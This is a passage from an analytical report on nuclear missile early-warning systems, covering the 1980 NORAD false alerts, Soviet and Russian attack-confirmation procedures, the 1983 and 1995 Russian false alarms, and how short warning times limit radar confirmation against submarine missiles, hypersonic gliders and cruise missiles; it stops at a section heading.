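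SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m., and two minutes later the threat assessment conference began and the president's airborne command post started to roll. After five minutes the officers determined that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Odom refers to two missiles and the senators to four, but he may have counted only those the conference discussed. He thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he judged it prudent from what he heard on the line.

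No sensor had made a false detection. A second sensor of a different kind would have agreed with the first and made the situation look worse. The officers needed a better forecast of where the missile would land, and they got it from more measurements of its path. Odom does not name the sensor that supplied them.

Harold Brown wrote to Carter in June that duty officers quickly dismiss most Soviet test launches because the missiles are heading somewhere harmless, but that a few look ambiguous long enough that SAC takes precautions. In a political crisis, officers would find it harder to dismiss a test launch if the missile's possible paths crossed American territory.

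### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a communications multiplexer formatted NORAD's messages for sending. In the spring of 1980, an integrated circuit in the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

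In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so a circuit that occasionally set one bit wrongly could turn a 0 into a 2. This also explains why the missile totals officers saw (2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020) contained only zeros and twos.

The fault first showed on 28 May, when SAC's screen displayed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took any action beyond a technical inquiry. It returned at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. Harold Brown gave Carter a detailed sequence in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which fits the senators' account closely:

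| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and within seconds 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and soon 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
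| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of a launch. NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because its data bypassed the multiplexer. SAC and the Pentagon also had direct feeds from the infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, and these showed no missiles. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that officers recognised the warning as false within two to three minutes.

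The senators give two more reasons for the officers' doubts. The numbers did not change in any order that an attack would follow, and different command posts saw different numbers. Neither clue was available in November, when a realistic simulation appeared on all the screens at once. On both occasions the direct sensor data contradicted the display, and would have done so however convincing the false attack looked.

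Ending the incident took ten times as long as recognising it. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically set off protective steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles. At Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position before the Pentagon told its crew to hold. By then, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

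Three days later NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Engineers had added a software trap to catch the bad data, but it failed. At 3.38 p.m. on 6 June the false numbers went out again over the live lines, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that some SAC crews started their engines but that the officers had resolved the alert without a threat assessment conference. This was the second time in seven months that a test on the operational system had alarmed the command posts.

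The 46-cent circuit is still only the most likely cause. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Laboratories examined the tarnish on the circuit's pins and concluded that it had not caused the failure.

### Two sensors, one computer

The June fault could produce false warnings that appeared to come from more than one sensor. SAC's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and, minutes later, 2,020 ICBMs listed as detections by the BMEWS radars. Both displays came from the same circuit, though they might have seemed to support each other because different sensors would have detected the submarine missiles.

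BMEWS reported to SAC only through NORAD, so SAC's only direct evidence about the ICBMs came from the satellites. If the satellite link had been down that night, SAC's officers would have had to rely on a telephone call to NORAD, whose computers had produced the error. In the common-cause formula, the shared computer raised β, the share of false alarms that reach both channels, and only the separate wiring of the satellites and PAVE PAWS limited it.

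In both November and June, the separate routes that carried data to the command posts mattered more than the difference between heat sensors and radar, because direct data from the satellites alone would have contradicted both false warnings.

Direct lines can carry false data too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two mistakes in March 1980, both involving sensors that normally reported directly. On 5 March the new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast, not yet in service, was running a simulation when its computer matched a simulated target to a real one and passed it to NORAD as genuine. NORAD called a missile display conference a minute later. On 6 March, during a test of the eastern satellite system, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real data. According to a second memo in the file, the cause was a wrong order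 from the satellite station at Buckley, in Colorado.

Neither mistake caused any military reaction, because a general was monitoring each test, and NORAD had also told everyone involved about the second test 72 hours ahead. But the incidents show how a simulation might defeat the check that had worked in November. If someone had fed a coordinated test attack into the system at the satellite station and the radar site, instead of at NORAD, the direct displays would have agreed with NORAD's. Officers would then have needed to know that a test was in progress to recognize the attack as false.

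### Repairs

In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown listed three contributors to the June alerts: the failed circuit, programs that detected errors poorly, and the lack of any way for NORAD's staff to see what they were sending. He thought fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner.

The engineers could not quickly replace the system's 552 broadly similar circuit boards, which were of commercial quality, so they concentrated on catching errors. The computers had been removing and restoring simple error checks as a message passed between parts of the system. If a digit changed in between, the restored check would match the wrong digit. NORAD extended the checks over the whole route, but these could still miss a burst of several errors, so it added a cyclic redundancy code. The sending computer treats the message as one long binary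 number, does a kind of division on it and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the remainders differ.

NORAD also removed the fields for missile numbers from the filler message, leaving only the status of the line, so a stray 2 could no longer turn it into an attack warning. Monitors on the outgoing lines sounded an alarm at NORAD whenever a warning message went out. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message. The command posts kept a permanent voice line open so an officer could tell the others at once that a display was false.

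While this work went on, NORAD sent its warnings through a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. This applied the reasoning behind dual phenomenology to the computers, since a fault in one design is unlikely to occur in the other. While using the backup, NORAD lost some of the displays that helped it assess an attack in detail. To prevent a repeat of the November 1979 alert, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which began work in September 1980.

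SAC's duty officer now had to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's data, "under most conditions", before alerting the crews. Budura's chronology gives a more precise version of the rule, in which SAC would wait for NORAD to state medium or high confidence in its system, or for direct data from the sensors. Under that rule the crews would probably have stayed in their barracks on 3 June.

The change also risked delaying the bombers in a real attack. Brown had explained to Carter that SAC no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, so the ones on the ground had to react to any warning, however unlikely. Comparing two displays takes seconds if both work, but a broken link could use up some of the few minutes the bombers had. The words "under most conditions" may cover that case. The detailed rules remain secret. The Department of Defense's *False Missile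 Alerts* (1980), declassified in January 2025, records a conference call to explain them to the commands, but the rules themselves are still blacked out.

### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June. They said that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the machines' false information and prevented any irreversible step.

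The evidence supports them on the narrow question. Officers doubted the warning within minutes, no bomber took off, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Brown reached the same conclusion but was more troubled. He told Carter that the June incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one.

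The senators undercut their own verdict in one passage. They found "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data was false, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. The question is serious because the conference on 3 June ended 32 minutes after the first false display. An ICBM would have arrived in less time than that, and a missile from a submarine near the coast in about a third of it. The sensors would still have reported a real attack, but the officers had just learned to distrust their screens.

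A real but harmless event in those 32 minutes could have caused trouble as well. NORAD evaluated 149 possible threats in 1980, so the chance that one would arrive in a given 32-minute period was about

149 × 32/525,600 ≈ 0.009

or 1 in 110. Most would not have matched the display, but a Soviet launch like the one in March would have put real missiles on the direct feeds while NORAD's channel was showing false ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, raises the same possibility of a Soviet test during a false alert. He adds that officers might have gone further if relations with Moscow had been worse. Sagan also objects that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for what were really weaknesses in the organisation and design of the command system.

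The history of the repairs partly supports Sagan. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November but got one only after two tests had caused alerts. GAO, which thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", found that the computer system was five years behind schedule and built on standard military machines that did not suit NORAD's work. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically. In June 1980, conflicting numbers on different screens had helped officers recognise a fault. But if the computers could disagree when nothing was broken, such conflicts would be a less reliable sign of a fault.

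## How the Soviet Union and Russia confirm an attack

Soviet planners built warning satellites and radars, as the United States did, but they planned to confirm an attack by detecting the explosions of its first warheads. American officers recognised the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because their satellites and radars detected no missiles. Soviet planners could not count on having that much time.

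### From alarm to launch order

Pavel Podvig, a Moscow-trained physicist who runs a Geneva-based research project on Russian nuclear forces, has pieced the procedure together from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for instance as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch".
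2. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces evaluate the alarm and pass it to the General Staff, the military high command. Some alarms may go up automatically, with the evaluations following.
3. The General Staff's duty officer calls the leaders over a secure network named Kavkaz. Podvig believes that the call must include the president (in Soviet times the General Secretary of the Communist Party), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
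4. If they agree to act, they send a preliminary command from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget.
5. The General Staff waits for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
6. The leaders order a launch or decide against one.

In peacetime the command system is physically unable to pass a launch order to the missiles. The preliminary command enables it to do so but does not launch anything. The leaders could therefore send the preliminary command on evidence too weak to justify a launch, much as SAC could start its bombers' engines on a single report.

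In case the leaders are killed, the preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirms nuclear explosions and loses contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The order can travel by Perimeter, a system of rockets that deliver it directly to the silos. Podvig concludes that the system never operated automatically, though he cites Soviet documents of the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode. Western writers often call this arrangement the Dead Hand and describe it as automatic. The journalist David Shipler quotes Valery Yarynich, a colonel who served in the central command of the Strategic Rocket Forces, as writing that the post's crew had to take part. If they found no seismic shock, jump in air pressure or radioactivity within a certain time, no missiles would fly. An explosion leaves several physical traces,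 so even this last confirmation need not depend on one kind of sensor.

The best evidence that Soviet leaders meant to wait comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Khromov wrote notes in the margins of a book on Russian nuclear forces that Podvig had edited, correcting its terms. Podvig translated two of the notes on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). They separate three kinds of strike:

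| Soviet term | When the leaders order the launch | Nearest American term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | On warning, before any warhead lands | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, while the attack continues | Launch under attack |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Retaliation after riding out the attack |

Writers often translate *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning, which hides how it differs from American launch under attack. Khromov wrote that the order for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* "can be issued only after first nuclear explosions" on the territory of the country under attack. Launch under attack, as Marsh uses the term, requires only that two kinds of sensor agree.

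Other sources disagree. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Soviet system as built on launch on warning and says that the posture remains in effect. Podvig was once closer to this view. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) wrote that Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime, but that supporting it in a crisis was almost certainly the warning system's main mission. In 2025 he still accepted that the procedure technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone, so the wait for explosions was a rule that the leaders could have broken. Khromov's notes are strong evidence that the rule existed, because an insider wrote them to correct this very point, but Podvig has no official document that states it.

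### Why satellites added little time

The Soviet government considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it. Rival missile designers were arguing over strategy at the time, in a dispute that insiders called the "small civil war", and a high-level commission settled it by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. One reason was geography, which still limits Russia. Podvig's 2006 article compares the two countries' positions:

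| | Attack on the United States | Attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of submarine missiles | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes or less |
| Time left once satellites and radars have both detected the attack | 20 to 25 minutes | 15 to 17 minutes, or as little as 10 |

The 25-minute figure reflects Russian practice in 2006, when Russian submarines no longer patrolled close to the American coast. American submarines could still fire from near Russia, and Russia's satellites could not detect launches from the Pacific. The radars matter even more, because the Soviet Union had no forward stations like those of BMEWS. Its radars stood much closer to the targets they protected, so an incoming missile rose above their horizon later in its flight.

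Infrared satellites could not solve this problem, because a leader who insists on two kinds of sensor has to wait for the radar, which reports later. The satellite makes the radar's warning more convincing but does not make it arrive sooner. The satellite's earlier warning is useful only to a leader who is prepared to act on it without the second check.

A country that waits for explosions before retaliating loses some of the missiles that the enemy is trying to destroy. Soviet planners thought they could accept this loss because American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of the silos, and the plan called for retaliation against a fairly small set of targets. Podvig cites a Soviet document which assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s the Soviet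 Union also hardened its missiles, from the electronics to the outer body, so that they could launch while warheads were landing on neighbouring silos. According to Khromov, this cost as much as building the hardened silos.

A nuclear explosion is a better test of whether an attack is real than agreement between satellite and radar. Sunlight, a test tape or a faulty circuit can make false missiles appear on a screen, and a shared computer can make them appear on several, but none of these can create a nuclear explosion. The remaining risk is that an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb coincides with a false alarm. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

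### 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union accepted its first warning satellites, named Oko ("eye"), for service in December 1982. Seven were working the following September. According to PBS, they looked across the edge of the Earth, so that a missile would stand out against black space after climbing five to ten miles. American satellites instead look down on the missile fields.

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, sunlight reflected from high clouds led the system to report a launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which the computer classed as a missile attack. The duty officer at the satellite command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had three ways to check the report.

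His crew first tested the equipment and software and found no fault. They then looked for the missiles in the satellite picture and did not find them. The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so this was not dual phenomenology. But the check bypassed the program that had raised the alarm, which a commission reportedly found had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Like the direct sensor lines at SAC in 1980, the visual check worked because it let people see the data before a computer had interpreted it.

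Radar offered a check of a different kind. Shipler and Physics Today both mention that Soviet radars showed nothing, and Shipler counts this among Petrov's reasons. The timing suggests that it could have told him very little. Shipler gives about 17 minutes as the time left when a Russian radar detects a missile from Wyoming. On a 30-minute flight, the radar would detect it roughly

30 − 17 = 13 minutes

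after launch. Petrov made up his mind in about five. At that point the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were on their way, so their emptiness had a likelihood ratio of 1. It became strong evidence several minutes later, in time for any senior officer who was still in doubt.

Petrov therefore decided on other grounds. In Podvig's account, he thought a surprise attack unlikely even at a tense time, knew the new system was unreliable, and did not believe the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. Shipler reports that he put the odds at 50-50. The small number of missiles was a good reason for doubt, but it depended on luck, since a larger patch of bright cloud could have produced a false report of a larger attack. Forden, writing for PBS, thinks a report of hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire.

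In a 2022 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig disputes the popular story that Petrov alone prevented a war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that Petrov's decision may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* also calls him the man who saved the world. However, at least three command centres stood above Petrov's, and only the General Staff could act. PBS says Petrov refused to pass the alarm on, but Podvig believes that the computer had already sent it up the whole chain, and that Petrov's contribution was to report that it was false. Even if every officer above him had believed the alarm, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

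Podvig's reading is more convincing, though it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes a tense autumn, with new American missiles due in Europe and NATO preparing an exercise on nuclear weapons. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov's report stopped the process at an early step, and several later safeguards would each also have had to fail before a missile was launched.

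Earlier Soviet false alarms had also reached the General Staff. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, and the radar reported an attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile trajectory that it used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led the General Staff to start the retaliation procedure.

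After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently put more warning satellites into geostationary orbit, according to PBS, to view the American missile fields from another angle. Sunlight that glints off a cloud towards one satellite will usually miss a satellite at a different angle, so the second view guarded against this cause of false alarms, though it did not add a second kind of sensor.

### 25 January 1995

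In January 1995, Russian radars raised the alarm while the satellites were observing other areas. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far north-west, detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was bigger than any launched from Andøya before.

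The radar had an unusually good view of the rocket. Olenegorsk is about 750 kilometres from Andøya, so with its beam four degrees above the horizon the radar could detect anything there higher than about 98 kilometres. According to the flight plan reproduced in MIT professor Theodore Postol's lecture slides, *A Route to Armageddon* (2022), the rocket passed that height 74 seconds after launch, just as its last stage ignited. The radar could then have tracked it for about 20 minutes as it flew north, away from Russia.

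Predicting where the rocket would land could not entirely rule out an attack. Russian technicians reportedly feared that it was a submarine missile whose warhead would explode high in the atmosphere, long before reaching the ground, to blind their radars ahead of a larger attack. Officers also needed to know whether that larger attack had begun.

Russia's satellites could help with that only in part. They watched the American missile fields and had no view of Norway, so they could neither confirm nor contradict the radar's report of this rocket. Postol calls the episode "the dog that didn't bark", after the Sherlock Holmes story in which silence is the clue, and his slides show that all nine satellites needed for round-the-clock coverage were in place. Forden reasons in the same way for PBS, writing that President Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was on its way. This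 is an inference from what the satellites could observe, as no public record shows what appeared on the display. It also applies only to land-based missiles. Podvig's 2006 article notes that the Russian satellites of the early 1990s could not detect launches at sea, and a submarine was the most likely source of both the blinding shot and the first missiles to follow it.

Podvig doubts that the alarm went far, so he does not credit the satellites with the outcome. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed this, and that some evidence suggests aides showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked a day after the launch. If Yeltsin did use it, he could at most have sent the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so. Forden, by contrast, writes that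 Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. That is hard to reconcile with his own argument that the satellites were showing Russian leaders that no full-scale attack on Russia was coming.

The disagreement affects estimates of the risk of accidental war. Barrett and colleagues assumed a one-third chance of a launch in calm periods, based on the 1995 incident alone. If Yeltsin never had to decide whether to launch, they had no cases, and the same method would give one half, the figure they guessed for crises. The higher figure would reflect only a lack of evidence about how leaders behave.

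### What "reliable data" means

In June 2020 Russia published a nuclear doctrine that listed the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. One was the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 Russia added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which also covers aircraft and cruise missiles.

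Neither clause mentions explosions, so their wording would let a Russian president order a launch while the attacking missiles were still in the air. Podvig agrees that the 2024 text clearly allows for launch on warning, and Shipler concludes that Russia seems to have revised the old practice of waiting. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian major general and arms-control researcher, had already treated launch on warning as a real option. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the American and Russian presidents to abandon it together and to stop rehearsing it. The text that the Carnegie Endowment (2015) published adds that Moscow had never explicitly said it would rely on retaliation after an attack.

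Podvig reads the doctrine more cautiously. The clauses state when Russia may use nuclear weapons, without committing it to do so, and a vague threat makes an attacker's planning harder. He argues that the procedure has probably stayed the same because the geography behind it has. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) described large building works at a command bunker in the Urals linked to Perimeter. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) replied that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never switched off, and that nothing in the evidence pointed to a change in the basic principles of command. Building a bunker that can survive an attack is consistent with a plan to wait for explosions but doesn't prove one, since a country that planned to launch on warning would also want a reserve in case it was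 too slow.

The word "reliable" could mean that satellites and radars must both report the launch, or that a single trusted source is enough. Its meaning is even less clear in the 2024 clause, because warning satellites and radars built to detect ballistic missiles are poorly suited to low-flying cruise missiles. Russia would need other sources of data to detect a massive air attack, and the doctrine does not say how it would check them. Podvig says only that Russia "may" be able to detect such an attack, and he points out that the clause does not require it to be nuclear.

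### What Russia's satellites can see now

Russia lost the last of its old warning satellites by February 2015, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, and launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November. It has launched six Tundra satellites, all into the same kind of elongated orbit as Oko. It plans to have ten, including some in geosynchronous orbit. Experts disagree about what the new satellites can detect and how many still work.

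Postol argues, partly from their orbits, that the Tundra satellites still look across the edge of the Earth, which would leave them blind to most of the planet. But his slides also mention American plans to put infrared satellites into orbits of this type to watch the far north, so the orbit alone does not show whether a satellite can look down. He also told Shipler that Russia has nine satellites, when two or three would be enough if they could look down. But nine is the number that Oko needed, and Russia had launched only five Tundra satellites when Postol gave his lecture in October 2022. Shipler adds an image from a newer satellite in which the atmosphere glows at the Earth's edge. The image shows that the satellite can look in that direction, but it does not show whether it can also look down.

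Podvig was "fairly confident" when he told Shipler that Tundra satellites appear to look down, but his evidence is also indirect. An Oko satellite had to keep a very precise orbit to hold the right view of the Earth's edge. Tundra satellites drift more, which makes sense if they can pick out a missile against the ground. But a satellite may also drift because it is failing, and this ambiguity misled Podvig. On 28 December 2025 he wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) that perhaps one satellite was still working, because the others had stopped making their regular corrections.

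Four days later, on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), Podvig partly withdrew the claim. Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites, had pointed out that the four newest were holding their positions over the Earth, while the two oldest had drifted away. Scott Tilley, another tracker, had found that all four began shifting west together around September 2025, which suggests a planned move, and had picked up normal radio signals from them. Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing but still thought the constellation looked unhealthy. The site's *Early warning* page now says four satellites may be operational. He believes four can cover every likely launch area continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take all ten.

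Ukrainian drones struck the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. Podvig's status page lists them as operational, but in August 2026 he wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that outsiders did not know whether they were working again.

Postol and Podvig agree that Russia has very little time, but they draw opposite conclusions. Postol estimates that radar would give Moscow seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from an American submarine. He estimates that a launch from silos would take 7 to 13 minutes, including the time to track the missiles, hold a conference, send the order and get the rockets safely clear. Because the leaders would have no time to think, he believes that Russia has adopted a posture in which its forces will launch automatically under certain conditions. Podvig argues that the shortage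 of time is why Russia does not try to launch on warning at all. Yarynich's description of the crew at the reserve post is evidence against full automation, but it dates from 2003, and the system may have changed since.

They therefore favor different remedies. Postol wants the United States to give Russia infrared sensors good enough to look down at the Earth, so that its leaders could check a radar alarm against the satellites. Podvig argued in 2006 that a sudden repair would raise officers' trust in the system faster than it raised the system's accuracy, and that their distrust was a safeguard, as it had been for Petrov. He saw the opposite danger in the American system, where officers who think it highly reliable may not question a convincing false alarm. His argument holds as long as Russian leaders wait for explosions before they fire. If they now mean to fire on "reliable data", a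 better satellite might be their only way to learn in time that a radar was wrong.

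## Attacks the second sensor sees late or not at all

American radars can confirm a launch from Russian silos about 20 minutes before impact. They give far less warning of a missile from a nearby submarine, or of a weapon that stays below their horizon until it is almost at its target. An attacker could also blind the radars or the satellites first.

### Missiles from submarines near the coast

A 1975 RAND report cited by the National Security Archive found that American Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president decided to launch. For the missiles to escape before warheads hit their silos, the president must decide at least that long before impact. The table compares that deadline with Marsh's times for the satellite and radar reports. The 12-minute and 9-minute flights are the longest and shortest in Marsh's range for submarine missiles, and the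 7-minute flight is a hypothetical one on an unusually low path.

| Minutes after launch | 12-minute flight | 9-minute flight | 7-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers classify the satellite report as a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar detects the missile | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Last moment for a decision to launch | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Impact | 12 | 9 | 7 |

On the 12-minute flight, a president acting on the satellite report alone would have two and a half minutes to decide. Waiting for the radar could use up all of that time, and with Marsh's slower radar times of 5.5 to 9.5 minutes, confirmation would always come too late. On the two shorter flights, the deadline passes before even the satellite report is ready, so skipping the radar check would not make launch under attack possible. These figures leave out the time needed to reach the president and explain the choices.

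The radar can detect a missile sooner after launch if the submarine is closer. By the horizon formula, a missile launched 2,000 kilometres away must climb to about 330 kilometres before the radar can detect it. One launched 1,000 kilometres away comes into view at about 80 kilometres, while its motors are probably still burning. A missile on a lower path would stay hidden for longer.

On such a path, called a depressed trajectory, the missile turns towards its target early and flies a flatter, shorter arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres, and possibly 3,000. The missiles would arrive in about the time bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. But a flatter path makes the warhead less accurate, and hitting a hardened target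 such as a silo would require a warhead that can steer as it falls. The CIA judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that the Soviet Union was unlikely to use depressed trajectories for its submarine missiles.

The fastest submarine attack therefore mainly threatens bombers, command posts and the president. SAC's bomber crews could start their engines on one report, without waiting for the second sensor. Russia has more reason to worry about its silos. The Los Alamos Study Group's 1998 briefing *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond* argued that American Trident missiles might be accurate enough to destroy those silos, and that warning times were so short that Russia might already be unable to launch its silo-based missiles under attack.

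### Gliders below the horizon

A large rocket accelerates a hypersonic glider to several kilometres per second, then releases it to glide through the upper atmosphere. HTV-2, an American test vehicle, was meant to glide below an altitude of 50 kilometres for about 60 per cent of a 7,600-kilometre flight (Wright and Tracy, *Hypersonic Weapons*, 2023). A steerable warhead on a long-range ballistic missile would spend well under 10 per cent of its path that low.

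In an earlier model based on HTV-2, Tracy and Wright had the vehicle begin its glide 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres along its path, at a height of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second. The horizon formula shows what this means for a radar near the target:

d = 6,371 × arccos( 6,371 / 6,420 ) ≈ 790 kilometres

At about 6 kilometres per second, the glider covers that distance in a little over two minutes. After a long glide, it would be slower and lower. If it were flying at 3.5 kilometres per second at an altitude of 37 kilometres, the radar would detect it about 685 kilometres away, a little over three minutes before impact. A radar farther forward could detect it earlier if the glider passed close enough.

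For a target 8,100 kilometres from the launch point, the glide takes at least 14 minutes and the whole flight at least 24. The satellites would report the launch in the first few minutes, because the rocket is as bright as an ICBM. Radar could not confirm the attack until two or three minutes before impact, too late to launch a Minuteman. The rule therefore delays confirmation by about 20 minutes, far longer than in any ICBM or submarine attack.

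Researchers disagree about whether satellites could keep tracking the glider by its own heat. Friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000 degrees, and Tracy and Wright estimated that even the old Defense Support Program satellites could detect it for most of the glide. *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (Candler and Leyva, 2022) simulated the airflow in more detail and found that the glider would emit much less heat. The table gives both estimates for a glider at 6 kilometres per second, in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of how strongly a source shines in one direction.

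| | Defense Support Program's band | Space-Based Infrared System's band |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | 370 |
| Candler and Leyva | 2.95 | 22.1 |
| Weakest source the satellite can detect | 20 | 6 |

Candler and Leyva's criticism is convincing. The earlier temperatures implied that the glider flew with its nose only 5.5 degrees above its direction of travel, which would not give it enough lift for level flight. At about 14 degrees, the angle of most efficient flight, the body shields its upper surface, which faces the satellite, from the airflow and keeps it cooler. By their figures, the older satellites would lose the glider after its rocket burned out, but the newer ones could still detect it.

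The Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace think tank, went further and wrote that the newer satellites cannot detect gliders after the rocket falls away. This claim conflicts with Candler and Leyva's result but may hold for slower, shorter-range gliders, which heat up less. The satellite detection thresholds are outsiders' estimates, so nobody can settle the question from public data.

Even a perfect track from space would not satisfy the rule, because the same satellites would detect the rocket's exhaust and the glider's hot skin, both by infrared. A long track is still better evidence than the first flash, because sunlight on a cloud can look like a launch for a minute or two but not like an object crossing an ocean at a plausible speed. A fault in the ground computers or a test recording could produce both a false launch signal and a false track.

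The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) disputes the claim that gliders leave a target too little time to identify and confirm an attack. Tracy and Wright also conclude that gliders are unlikely to cut a country's response time by much, since they are slower than ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories and satellites will detect their launch. Both points are sound if a country needs only one kind of sensor, but if it also requires radar, the time left after confirmation falls from about 20 minutes to two or three.

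### Cruise missiles and bombers

A cruise missile flies like a small jet aircraft, so it has no bright boost phase for a satellite to detect, apart from a brief rocket burn if it is launched from a ship, a submarine or the ground. The Mitchell Institute says current satellites cannot detect its weak heat. Bombers are sometimes easier to detect. According to Hayes, the early warning satellites picked up Soviet Backfire bombers so often that the Air Force set up a project called Fast Walker to use the data. The Backfire's afterburners burn extra fuel in the exhaust, and a bomber that cruises without afterburners gives off far less heat.

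Ground radar does little better against low-flying missiles. A radar at ground level can detect a missile 100 metres up only within about 36 kilometres, which a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers in under two and a half minutes. An aircraft flying at 10 kilometres could detect the same missile from about 390 kilometres, giving about 26 minutes' warning, but only if it was patrolling in the right place. In the early Cold War the United States used 256 ground radars, radar aircraft and offshore platforms to watch for Soviet bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hayes doubts that today's system, which concentrates on ballistic missiles, can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

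Bombers take hours to arrive, so officers have time to find a second source, such as a fighter pilot sent up to look. With cruise missiles, the greater danger is a missed attack. If neither infrared satellites nor ground radars detect them, officers may first learn of the attack when a missile explodes.

### Blinding the sensors

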